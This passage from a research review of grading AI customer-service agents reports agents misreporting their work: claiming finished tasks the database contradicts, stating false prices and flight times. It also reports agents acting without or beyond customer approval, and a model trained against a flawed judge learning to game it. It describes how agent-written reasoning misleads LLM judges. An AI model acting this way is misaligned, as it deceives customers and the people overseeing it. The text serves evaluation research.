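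Shang and colleagues also applied their trained guard to finished runs, using VIOLA, a benchmark of labelled runs in which several agents work together. It contains 114 runs with an average of 15 calls. Here they added a confirmation step, where the guard reviews its own suspicions:

1. The guard examines each recorded call. If it suspects a violation, it must quote the policy clause and the evidence.
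2. Ordinary code checks that the quoted text really appears in the input.
3. The same guard then reviews the suspected violation. It should drop the finding if the instruction was optional, the rule didn't apply to that agent, or the evidence shows that the agent complied.
4. The run counts as violating if at least one finding survives.

If the review removed half of the false flags in the 2% example, the share of compliant runs wrongly failed would drop from 26% to 14%. But a model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistake, and the review can also discard real violations.

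Even with the confirmation step, the guard wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 compliant runs and missed 18 of the 96 violating ones. Before training, the same model with the same step wrongly flagged 11 compliant runs and missed 26 violating ones. After training, the guard therefore caught eight more violating runs but raised one more false alarm. The effect of the confirmation step is unknown because Shang and colleagues report no comparison without it.

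The trained guard judged 74% of the runs correctly. Flagging every run would have been correct 84% of the time, because only 18 runs were compliant. That is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%, but even 44% would be far too high for a grader.

### Comparing judges with human labels

The best evidence that a judge can misread the confirmation rule comes from PROBE, Mishra and colleagues' method for training models to test agents. They test it in a simulated flight-booking service with 20 rules. Code checks 16 of them. During training, a judge helped check the other four, which seemed to require understanding language: getting explicit confirmation before a change, not revealing internal prices, mentioning premium options, and suggesting a return flight.

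Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases under these four rules by hand, and disagreed about only one. The judge's verdicts on the other 207 compare with their labels like this:

| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge found none | 4 | 44 |

The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations, a recall of 90%, but 121 of its 159 flags were false, so its precision was only 24%. It agreed with the people in 39.6% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.084 between the judge and the people. It was 0.985 between the two people, so the rules were clear enough to apply.

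The judge's precision was zero on the rule that the agent must get confirmation before changing a booking. The agent hardly ever changed a booking, so it had few chances to break this rule, and a coded check found no changes without earlier confirmation. The judge had apparently flagged conversations in which there was nothing to confirm yet.

A grader could avoid that mistake by using code to find each write, which is easy, and asking the judge only whether the earlier messages contain valid approval for that write. If the agent made no writes, the grader can skip this check.

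Asking the judge again wouldn't have exposed its mistakes, because repeated calls agreed on more than 90% of labels in a separate sample of 50 conversations. This consistency is also a reason to doubt confirmation steps in which a model reviews its own findings.

Errors like these can grow when developers train a model against the judge. Mishra and colleagues rewarded their testing model for provoking violations. With one training method, the judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302 during training, and the coded check verified none of them. The model had learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged. An agent trained on a faulty judge's scores could likewise learn to be graded as compliant without following the procedure.

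Human labels are sometimes less clear-cut than in the PROBE study. For HINTBench, the benchmark of risky steps by Wang and colleagues, three annotators decided whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate runs. They were unanimous on 71%, with a kappa of 0.54. The benchmark keeps only the runs that all three accepted, so it tests judges on the clearer cases.

### Violations that judges miss

To measure how often a judge misses violations, a researcher needs runs whose violations are known in advance. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) takes correct runs of a scripted support agent and inserts one fault into each. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with six types of fault. In one type, the agent refunds an order without checking whether it is eligible.

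Each faulty run has a matching clean run, so Mohammadi can check whether a judge responds to the fault or just flags runs of that kind. A judge built on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 clean ones, so the 99% is not evidence that it can detect the faults.

A judge's accuracy depends on what it reads and what it is told to check. Mohammadi gave another model, Qwen2.5 14B, only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 33% of clean runs. When a fault didn't change the reply, it flagged the faulty run exactly as often as the matching clean run. When the same model was shown the whole run and told to check each step, it caught all 200 faults of this kind and flagged no clean runs. Taking a majority vote over three judgments tripled the work without measurably improving the results.

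The step-by-step judge did much worse on the agent's messages. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the final reply, and the judge caught it in nine. It caught one of the promises every time and almost never caught the other three.

The judge caught every skipped eligibility check without a false alarm, but so did Mohammadi's rule-checking program. The judge was weak at detecting invented promises, where a program does need help. This is a problem for anyone who wants a judge to catch what code misses. The runs are also short and follow a single script, which is easier than the improvised conversations of τ-bench.

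A judge can also err in the opposite direction to the one in the PROBE study, by missing violations. To label training data, Shang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge tool calls using the policy and the calls' results, then compared its labels with those of an executable check. Of the 1,095 calls that the check found in violation, the model labelled 180 (16%) as compliant. Of the 1,941 that the check found compliant, the model flagged only 11 (0.6%). Nobody has settled all of these disagreements, and some may be errors in the check.

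Few studies outside a laboratory measure what automated evaluation misses. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined test conversations with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders and is run by their employer, Lumivate. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automated evaluation had caught two of them (22%). With only nine problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%.

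In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated gate failed none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate checks only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few hard-coded assertions. It does not use the judge's quality scores, so the lack of failures does not mean the judge missed all 23 defects.

The judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes concerned confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. A separate category for each kind of rule, as in AgentPex, would at least have distinguished a missing confirmation from a lapse in tone.

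Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge did worse when a problem spanned several turns. In one test, the customer asks for the total on a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then writes "ok cool, just confirm my order". Whether this is a valid confirmation depends on a proposal made three turns earlier. A judge that focuses mainly on the last exchange can't tell whether the agent has since changed the price or lost track of the order.

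Judges also struggle to locate errors in a run. HINTBench includes skipped confirmations and checks among its five categories of failure, and its runs average 24 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at deciding whether a run was risky. When it also had to locate the faulty steps to within three steps and name the right category, it scored 46, and with twelve finer categories it scored 36. A reviewer who relies on these locations will often look in the wrong place and take longer to verify the judge's flags.

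### How common violations must be for a flag to mean much

Precision depends on how often agents break the rules, as well as on the judge. Let v be the share of runs with a violation, R the judge's recall and f the share of compliant runs it wrongly flags. The precision is

vR / (vR + (1 − v)f).

Mohammadi works through a case where 5% of runs are faulty. The judge that sees only the request and the reply would have a precision of 9%, so about ten of every eleven flags would be false. The step-by-step judge would have perfect precision if it never flagged clean runs. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, which would reduce its precision to 55%.

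The violations that the same judge reports therefore become less reliable as agents improve. Most of these test sets are full of violations, so a team that validated its judge on one can't assume the same precision for an agent that rarely breaks a rule. The team needs a large set of compliant runs to measure f, and Mohammadi's hundred runs are too few.

### Judges that believe the agent

A transcript includes the agent's account of what it did, which can mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests this on 800 runs of web tasks by rewriting the agents' stated reasoning and leaving their actions and the results unchanged. A judge that relied only on the actions and results would give the same verdict, but the rewritten reasoning raised the rate at which judges accepted failed runs by up to 90%.

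Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. Warning the judges in their instructions and giving them more computation reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The judges decided whether agents had succeeded at web tasks rather than whether they had followed a procedure. Still, a customer-service agent that writes "I've verified your identity" without doing a lookup could mislead a judge in the same way.

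One defence is to make the judge cite evidence that the agent couldn't have written: the lookup tool's result for the identity check, and the customer's message for the confirmation. AgentPolicyForge's quotation-checking code could be extended to require that each quote come from one of these sources. It would then reject a quote of the agent's claim that Davis had already agreed, though the judge would still have to interpret what Davis herself wrote.

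## How often a correct final state hides a violation

Three studies from 2026 measured how much final-state comparison misses by inspecting the trajectories of runs that τ-bench or its successors had passed. One found violations in 27% to 78% of these runs, depending on the model and domain. Another reported 83%, and the third reported 8% to 17%.

The range of 27% to 78% comes from Cao and colleagues. They call a run a "corrupt success" if the benchmark counts it as a success but it fails at least one of six further conditions.

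### Six conditions on top of the benchmark's score

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline domains. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged the runs using the policy, the task's answer key and the full transcript, and had to name the turn in which each failure occurred.

The examples in this table are illustrative breaches in the Mei Davis task.

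| Condition | What it requires | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the policy | Returning the bottle without a yes |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent tells the customer about the policy is true | Inventing a 30-day limit on returns |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions match its tool calls | Announcing a return it never filed |
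| Data faithfulness | Prices, dates and other details match the tool results | Quoting a refund of $45.04 instead of $54.04 |
| Intent adherence | The agent respects the customer's stated wishes and reads their information correctly | Transferring Davis to a human after she refused a transfer |
| Question fulfilment | The agent answers every direct question or explains why it can't | Ignoring her question about when the refund will arrive |

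The first four conditions make up what Cao and colleagues call procedural integrity, and the last two belong to interaction quality. The judge gives each a 1 or a 0, and the gate multiplies them:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆,

where U is the benchmark's own score for the run. A single 0 turns a success into a failure.

Cao and colleagues excluded their tests of tone, exposed personal data and account identity from the gate because all three models scored perfectly on them in both domains.

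### What the gate removed

| Domain | Model | Success rate | After the gate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
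| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The airline domain has 50 tasks, so four trials make 200 runs per model. GPT-5 succeeded in 120 of its 200 runs (60%). After the gate, 88 successes remained (44% of all runs). The other 32 were corrupt, which is 27% of the original 120 successes.

The gate also reversed the order of Mistral and Kimi in retail. Mistral led 0.68 to 0.61 on the original score but trailed 0.16 to 0.27 after the gate. A company choosing between the two by score would pick a different model depending on the grader.

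Pass^4, the chance that four runs of a task all succeed, falls when runs with a violation count as failures. GPT-5 reached the correct result in all four runs of 22 airline tasks, but only nine of those tasks had four runs without a violation. It succeeded at least once in 37 tasks, and at least once without a violation in 34. GPT-5 could therefore do nearly all of those 37 tasks without a violation, but it didn't do so reliably.

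### What the agents had done wrong

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline domain and counted how many broke each condition. One run can appear in several rows.

| Condition broken | GPT-5 (32 runs) | Kimi-K2-Thinking (36 runs) | Mistral-Large-3 (63 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Policy faithfulness | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Data faithfulness | 2 | 8 | 27 |
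| Execution consistency | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Intent adherence or question fulfilment | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Of GPT-5's 37 errors, 13 (35.1%) fall under policy compliance. Most of the others concern what the agent said, such as stating a wrong cancellation rule or making a promise it didn't keep. An agent can misstate a rule and still take every required step in the right order.

If the gate had tested only policy compliance, it would have removed 13 of GPT-5's 120 airline successes (11%), 14 of Kimi's 96 (15%) and 23 of Mistral's 80 (29%). The gate removed 27%, 38% and 78% with all six conditions. There is no such breakdown for retail, but GPT-5 met the policy condition in 91% of its retail runs, so at most about 12% of its retail successes can have violated policy.

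Even the published counts for policy compliance combine different kinds of violations, because the judge could fail a run for a forbidden action, a forbidden decision or a missing check. The examples include offers of compensation that the policy doesn't allow and needless transfers to a human. One of Kimi's runs, in which the agent acted without explicit confirmation, is instead listed under execution and intent. We therefore can't tell from the study how often a successful run lacked a required check or confirmation.

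Some of the runs that Cao and colleagues describe in detail do break the confirmation rule. In one, a customer named James Taylor asked to move to a nonstop flight and have the refund put on a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, and Kimi then sent the $414 to his gift card without asking him again. The gold state also put the refund on the gift card, so the run passed. Kimi made the same unapproved switch in another customer's task.

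A user's yes before the write doesn't rule out a violation either. When Omar Rossi asked to upgrade a basic economy ticket, Mistral quoted him $69 without looking up the price, and he agreed to pay that from his gift card. The upgrade cost $209. The database ended in the gold state, and a program that checked only for a yes before the write would also have passed the run. To catch this violation, the grader has to compare the amount Rossi approved with the amount the agent charged.

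Some of the harm came from false statements by the agents. In the other run with an unapproved switch, Kimi also told the customer that one of his new flights left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m. GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a gold member, found that she was a regular member, and still called her a gold member in its handoff note to a human agent. A company could reasonably reject a run for either statement, even if the agent had skipped no step. The gate is therefore a better measure of how many successes a company would find unacceptable than of how often agents skip a step.

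### How far the flags can be trusted

The manual review confirmed 124 of the 131 airline cases, or about 94% to 95% for each model (30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral). Without the false alarms, the corrupt shares would be 25%, 35% and 75%, so false alarms explain little of the airline result.

The review didn't cover the roughly 165 airline successes that the judge had passed. Some of those may contain violations, so the true shares could be higher.

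The evidence for retail is weaker. People confirmed 134 (89%) of 150 randomly sampled flags of various kinds. Cao and colleagues checked two other kinds of flag automatically, by testing whether the agent had made a call that the answer key didn't list. Of 171 flags for a forbidden action, 155 passed. But an unlisted call can be a harmless lookup, so passing doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule.

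Errors at these rates probably wouldn't change the retail ranking. Even if all of Kimi's retail flags were correct, at least a fifth of Mistral's would have to be false for the two to tie again. The pass^4 figures are more sensitive to judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs independently, it would wrongly fail about 19% of the tasks with four clean runs.

GPT-5, which had the lowest share of corrupt successes, also judged its own runs. The review could identify false alarms, but not whether GPT-5 had judged those runs leniently.

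The human labels contain at least one inconsistency. In runs of the same airline task, GPT-5 and Mistral both told the customer that she couldn't add travel insurance after booking. Cao and colleagues label this a correct refusal by GPT-5 but an invented restriction by Mistral. Their description of the expected outcome agrees with the refusal. Mistral's run is still a corrupt success because it has other serious faults, but the inconsistency makes the counts for individual conditions less certain than the count of corrupt runs.

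### Successes that happened by accident

Some runs reached the gold state only because the conversation ended too early. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed and sent its stop marker in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to act.

This happened to both GPT-5 and Mistral in the insurance task. The customer, Sophia Taylor, has a family emergency and wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. The gold state is the unchanged database.

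GPT-5 refused to cancel or change the ticket and offered the user a new booking for $186. She accepted, but the run ended before the agent could book it. The policy allowed the booking, but if the agent had made it, the database would have differed from the gold state and the run would have failed. The booking would still have satisfied the task's natural-language assertions, which only ruled out cancelling or changing the old reservation.

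Mistral offered to cancel the ticket and give her a $100 certificate that she wasn't entitled to. She accepted, but this run also ended before Mistral did either. One more turn would probably have exposed a forbidden database write. The benchmark gave both runs full marks.

The gate penalized both agents for not carrying out what the customer had confirmed, although neither had a chance to. GPT-5 also made a real mistake when it tried to transfer her to a human after she refused. Cao and colleagues attribute four of Mistral's 14 execution failures to stop markers. A better simulator would therefore change the rate of corrupt success even if the agents behaved the same way.

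An agent that simply fails to act can also look compliant when the gold state is the unchanged database. Raj Sanchez, the customer who claims that a representative has approved his cancellation, has five reservations. Kimi opened three of them, but not the one he was asking about. It mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for his trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia and transferred him to a human. The run passed because Kimi hadn't cancelled anything.

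### Why the published rates differ

The 83% comes from the AgentPex study by Sharma and colleagues, and the 8% to 17% from the near-miss study by Rabinovich and colleagues.

| Study | Rules counted | Denominator | Detector | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Six conditions on actions, statements and service | Runs that the benchmark passed | GPT-5 as judge | GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Mistral-Large-3 | 27% to 78% |
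| Sharma and colleagues | Rules extracted from the prompt and tool descriptions, and a predicted plan | 58 runs with full reward | GPT-5 mini as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Lookups that the airline policy requires before a write | Runs with at least one write, including failed runs | Code | Six models, including GPT-5-chat, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 | 8% to 17% |

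These three figures measure different quantities, because each depends on which rules were checked. For any fixed set of runs, adding a rule can raise the share with a violation but never lower it. GPT-5's airline figure is 11% with one condition and 27% with six. In the AgentPex study, one rule, against sending text and a tool call in the same message, accounts for nearly all of the 83%. Another rule in that study requires the agent to use the calculator, and Claude broke it 11 times by doing arithmetic in its messages, at least once correctly.

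Researchers don't agree on how many rules the airline policy contains. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, uses 16 handwritten clauses to check the actions of airline agents. AgentPex's two main lists contain 104 partly overlapping rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a verifier for agents' actions, divides the policy into 43 requirements, 29 (67%) of which can be verified only from the dialogue or an earlier lookup. The near-miss detector covers some of the lookups but none of the confirmations.

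A small change to the list of rules can substantially change the measured violation rate. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into programs that check tool calls, measured violations in the retail domain of τ²-bench. An audit found that the checker lacked two rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for the same item. Adding them raised the measured violation rate from 27.7% to 30.8% for unguarded agents and from 3.3% to 6.9% for guarded ones, although the agents' behaviour was the same in both counts.

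The denominators also differ. Rabinovich and colleagues divide their near-misses by the number of runs with a write. Dividing by the number of runs that reached the gold state instead gives about 7% for GPT-oss-120b and 16% for GPT-5-chat, with the other four models in between. That denominator is comparable with the one Cao and colleagues use, but the rules still differ. Sharma and colleagues chose their runs so that about 35% would be successful and no task would appear more than twice per model, which means their 58 successes are not a random sample of Claude's successes.

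Detector errors add another difference, because the reported rate includes false alarms and omits missed violations. Suppose 11% of the successful runs contain a violation and the detector catches 90% of those. It would report 14% if it wrongly flagged 5% of the compliant runs, but 28% if it wrongly flagged 20%. The manual review makes that many false alarms unlikely in Cao and colleagues' airline runs. Sharma and colleagues checked far fewer verdicts, and only in the telecom domain.

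The most comparable figures for how often agents broke rules about actions are the 11% to 29% from the policy condition and the 7% to 16% from near-misses, both as shares of successful airline runs. But they cover different rules and models, and neither includes every procedural violation.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models, all but one released in 2026, on different tasks, in which the agent helps a patient obtain care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Each model attempted 47 simulated cases, built from real ones, three times each, for a total of 1,974 runs.

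A program checks each action when the agent takes it, and no language model decides the grade. The agent must have the necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share records, and must have confirmed each fact it uses against a suitable source. It must also avoid actions that the case prohibits.

Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs but broke at least one of these rules in 254 of them (28%). In 164 of the 254 runs, the agent lacked a permission it needed. In 126, it acted or sent a message without the required evidence, and in 88 it took a prohibited action. Some runs had more than one kind of violation.

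Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, compared with 66.0% for Grok 4.6. But each model both reached the outcomes and followed the rules in only 52.5% of its runs. Opus 5 broke a rule in 36% of the runs where it reached the required outcomes. Among models that completed more than half their runs, this share ranged from 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 40% for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

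Each model's share is calculated only from its own successful runs, so these shares don't compare the models on equal terms. Violations occurred in 11% of successful runs on the easiest cases and 45% on the hardest. A model that completes more of the hard cases can therefore have a higher share of violations even if it is no more likely to commit one on any given case.

The result also doesn't show exactly what final-state comparison would have missed. A run counts as successful here if it reaches the required outcomes, even if it also changes something else. A comparison with a complete gold state might have caught some of the 254 runs, such as those that left a false entry on a form. But the grader may also miss violations, because it leaves out 134 rules of conduct that require judgment. A language model translates the agent's requests into operations that the program can check, and Vasudevan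 and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy in the graded runs.

In one case, a patient wants a mobility scooter. Sixteen runs reached every required outcome, but in all sixteen the agent made the same false statement on a consent form. In one run, Claude Opus 5 got the patient's permission to contact his primary care office, then ticked a box stating that he had reviewed how to revoke his consent, which it had never discussed with him. It later cited the same permission when it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, although the permission covered only the primary care office. As with Omar Rossi's $69, the agent used a real approval for something the person hadn't approved.

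Agents don't seem to break these rules to save effort. When the same model completed the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation was six steps longer on average. The violations also tended to recur. Among the model-case pairs with a missing permission in at least one of three runs, 68% had one in at least two. Repeating a task and keeping only the runs with a correct outcome would therefore often preserve the same violation.

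Vasudevan and colleagues also reran one model, Muse Spark 1.2, on the same cases and rules with its reasoning reduced to the minimum. The share of runs with correct outcomes fell from 52.5% to 44.0%, while the share that also followed the rules fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. The share of successful runs that broke a rule therefore rose from about 16% to about 61%. Grading only the outcomes would have shown a drop of 8.5 percentage points and missed the rise in violations.

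## Combining the two checks

Trajectory inspection can also miss failures. Suppose an agent identifies Mei Davis, reads her order, lists the details of the return and gets her confirmation. It then tells her that it has filed the return, but it never calls the return tool. The agent hasn't broken any rule about what must happen before a write, because it made no write. A check of those rules would pass the run, but the database comparison would fail it because the return is missing.

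### Agents that claim to have finished

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it.

Advani took 9,876 τ²-bench runs, covering eight model families, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 had failed the benchmark's grading. A program sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message. It counted wording such as "successfully" or "has been" as a claim of completion, and "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" as an admission that the task was unfinished. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases.

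| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer has tools that can show whether the phone works. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain gives the customer tools.

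Human labels matched the program's on 91.5% of the 200 failed runs that people labeled. But the program checks only whether the agent claimed to have finished a task that it failed. Some of the 616 runs may therefore involve a wrong action rather than an invented one, as when an agent exchanges the wrong lamp and truthfully reports the exchange.

In a simulation with deterministic tools, the trajectory contains enough information to detect all of this, because anyone with the starting database could replay the calls and get the final state. Replay is less reliable in live systems, where tool calls can fail silently or return stale results, as Sharma and colleagues point out. But language-model judges did badly even in the simulation. Advani asked five of them whether the agent had completed the task, using several prompts. The best result for telling false successes from real ones was an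 area under the ROC curve of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Supplying the expected actions and the grading criteria didn't improve on that. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true, and rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes.

Simple classifiers that count words and word pairs scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Their scores fell to 0.70 or lower when they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. One classifier caught 72% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs, but half of its flags were wrong.

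Advani gives 13% as the corresponding figure for the best judge, but this isn't comparable with the classifier's figure. The judge's published precision and recall are consistent only if nearly half the runs in its test were false successes. Then even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would catch only about 21% of the false successes. The area under the curve doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it is better evidence that the classifier outperformed the judge.

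Such a classifier is useful for live conversations, where nobody has worked out the correct final state in advance. A test suite with a gold state doesn't need one, because the database comparison finds the mismatch directly.

### The four possible results

Applying both checks to a finished run gives one of four results. The trajectory check in this table covers identification, the status lookup and confirmation.

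| Final state | Trajectory | Example from the Davis task | What a developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The agent states both amounts, gets a yes and returns the bottle | The agent did this task properly, as far as the checks reach |
| Pass | Fail | The agent returns the bottle without waiting for a yes | The result was right this time, but the same habit could harm a customer who wanted something else |
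| Fail | Pass | The agent gets a yes, announces the return and never calls the tool | The agent kept to the procedure but didn't do the job, or the task itself is faulty |
| Fail | Fail | The agent exchanges the pet bed and chair without asking | The skipped step may have caused the wrong result |

When a run fails only the final-state check, someone has to read the transcript to find out why. The agent may have made a mistake, the simulated customer may have contradicted its instructions, or the answer key may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's flight booking through a policy loophole may also be a case where only the final-state check fails. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts to determine whether the agent erred or the grader rejected a valid solution.

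When both checks fail, the order of events can help a grader tell whether the failures share a cause. If the agent exchanged the items before Davis could object, asking first would probably have prevented the incorrect database change, and one correction to the agent might fix both faults. If the agent skipped the identity check and separately picked the wrong chair, it has two problems.

### Giving one judge both kinds of evidence

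A developer could instead let a single judge examine the trajectory and the database together. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared this with separate judges. They looked for harm done by agents that operate computers, such as copying private files or replacing a saved payment card. The judge model and the definition of harm stayed the same, and only the evidence changed:

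- The trajectory judge read the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message.
- The state judge had read-only tools for inspecting the environment afterwards, but no record of what the agent had done or said.
- The combined judge had the trajectory and the tools.

The "either judge" column counts a harm as caught if the trajectory judge or the state judge reported it.

| Environment | Confirmed harms | Trajectory judge | State judge | Either judge | Combined judge |
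|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Human-labelled computer tasks | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

Of the 127 harms, both judges caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the trajectory judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. Together, the two separate judges therefore caught 86% of the harms, compared with 78% for the state judge alone and 60% for the trajectory judge alone.

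The combined judge investigated less than the state judge, making 12.6 tool calls per run against 24.1 on the 150 human-labelled runs. The paper's abstract states that it also missed more harms, but the counts support this only in the browser, where the difference was a single run. Across all three environments, the combined judge caught 102 harms and the state judge caught 99. The evidence for keeping the judges separate is that the combined judge investigated less and that the two separate verdicts did modestly better than the combined one.

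Setia and colleagues also varied the wording of the task while keeping the agent's main action and its result the same. The trajectory judge caught four of six harmful runs when the task asked the agent for a compliance report, but only one of six when the task also described the action as authorised. The state judge caught all six with both wordings. With six runs per wording, the difference in the trajectory judge's results could be due to chance.

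These results apply only partly to procedural rules. The state judge did well because most of the harms had changed a file or a record, whereas a missing confirmation usually changes neither. The ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught are the closest cases to a skipped step. In eight of them, the agent went along with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. Setia and colleagues acknowledge that a test built from harms with real effects understates how much the trajectory matters.

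Disagreement between the checks also means something different here. Their two judges both assessed whether the agent had caused harm, so one had to be wrong whenever they disagreed. A database comparison tests the final state and a procedural check tests whether the agent followed the rules, so they can disagree when both are right. If an agent returns the bottle without first getting a yes, the run correctly passes the database comparison and correctly fails the procedural check.

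The drop in investigation suggests withholding the database result from the judge. The judge doesn't need it to decide whether Davis gave a valid yes, and seeing that the database came out right might make the judge less thorough.

### Forming a verdict

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a requirement that every grader pass, or a mixture. Like partial credit, a weighted total can let a correct database make up for a missing confirmation. SOPBench and the six-condition gate of Cao and colleagues avoid this by requiring every check to pass. AgentPex caps the overall score at the lowest score on any critical check. A developer can also report separate scores for the result and the procedure.

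The choice can change which agent looks better. Suppose two agents each complete 100 runs of the same tasks, and a missing confirmation is the only procedural violation:

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state, confirmation obtained | 65 | 70 |
| Correct state, no confirmation | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong state, no violation | 5 | 22 |
| Wrong state, no confirmation | 5 | 3 |

Suppose the capped score treats both checks as critical, with a score of 0 for a wrong final state and 60 out of 100 for a missing confirmation. Each run then gets the lower of its two scores.

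| Scoring method | Agent A | Agent B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only | 90 | 75 | A |
| Every check must pass | 65 | 70 | B |
| Capped score, averaged over runs | 80 | 73 | A |
| Two numbers, state and procedure | 90 and 70 | 75 and 92 | Each leads on one |

Agent A's capped score is (65 × 100 + 25 × 60) / 100 = 80. A beats B whenever a run with a missing confirmation earns more than 25 points, so the ranking depends on the penalty chosen for that violation.

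A could still be the better choice for the company, even though B has more runs without any fault. If the company can make its tools refuse unconfirmed writes, it can prevent most of A's violations. That change would do little for the 22 runs in which B followed the procedure but got the wrong result. This difference is visible only when the two numbers are reported separately.

Real models can differ in the same way. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on procedures that used artificial arithmetic tools. A program scored how well each run followed the rules and whether its final answer was right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs, with an average compliance score of 0.74. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.87, but was right in only 43% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did well on the choice of tools and their arguments, but its main weakness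 was the overall order of calls, where it satisfied only 15% of the checks.

Readers can't tell from two averages how often a run passes both checks. Agent A's 90 and 70 could mean that anywhere from 60 to 70 runs were fully correct, and B's 75 and 92 could mean anywhere from 67 to 75. Publishing the counts for all four combinations of pass and fail would give readers the exact number and let them apply their own rule for combining the checks.

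### How a strict rule accumulates false failures

If a run must pass every check, each added grader can increase the share of good runs that fail. Suppose the database comparison fails 5% of good runs because of faulty answer keys, a program that checks lookups fails 3%, and two judges, one for confirmation and one for disclosure, fail 5% each. If the errors are independent, the four graders together fail 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 17%, of good runs. If a task counts only when four runs all pass, an agent that does everything right would lose about 52% of its tasks.

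Combining the two checks produces fewer false alarms when their errors overlap. On 86 harmless runs, the trajectory judge of Setia and colleagues raised 6 false alarms and the state judge 14. If the errors had been independent, at least one judge would have flagged about 19 runs, but the actual number was 15 because both wrongly flagged the same five. The pair caught additional harms, but still wrongly flagged more than twice as many runs as the trajectory judge alone.

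When an agent must pass every check, adding another makes sense only if it catches enough violations that the others miss. A second judge that checks the same messages for the same missing confirmation may add false failures and catch few new violations.

### Using the grade as a training reward

Developers also use graders to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training encourages or discourages what the agent did in that run. Some versions also divide this difference by the spread of the rewards.

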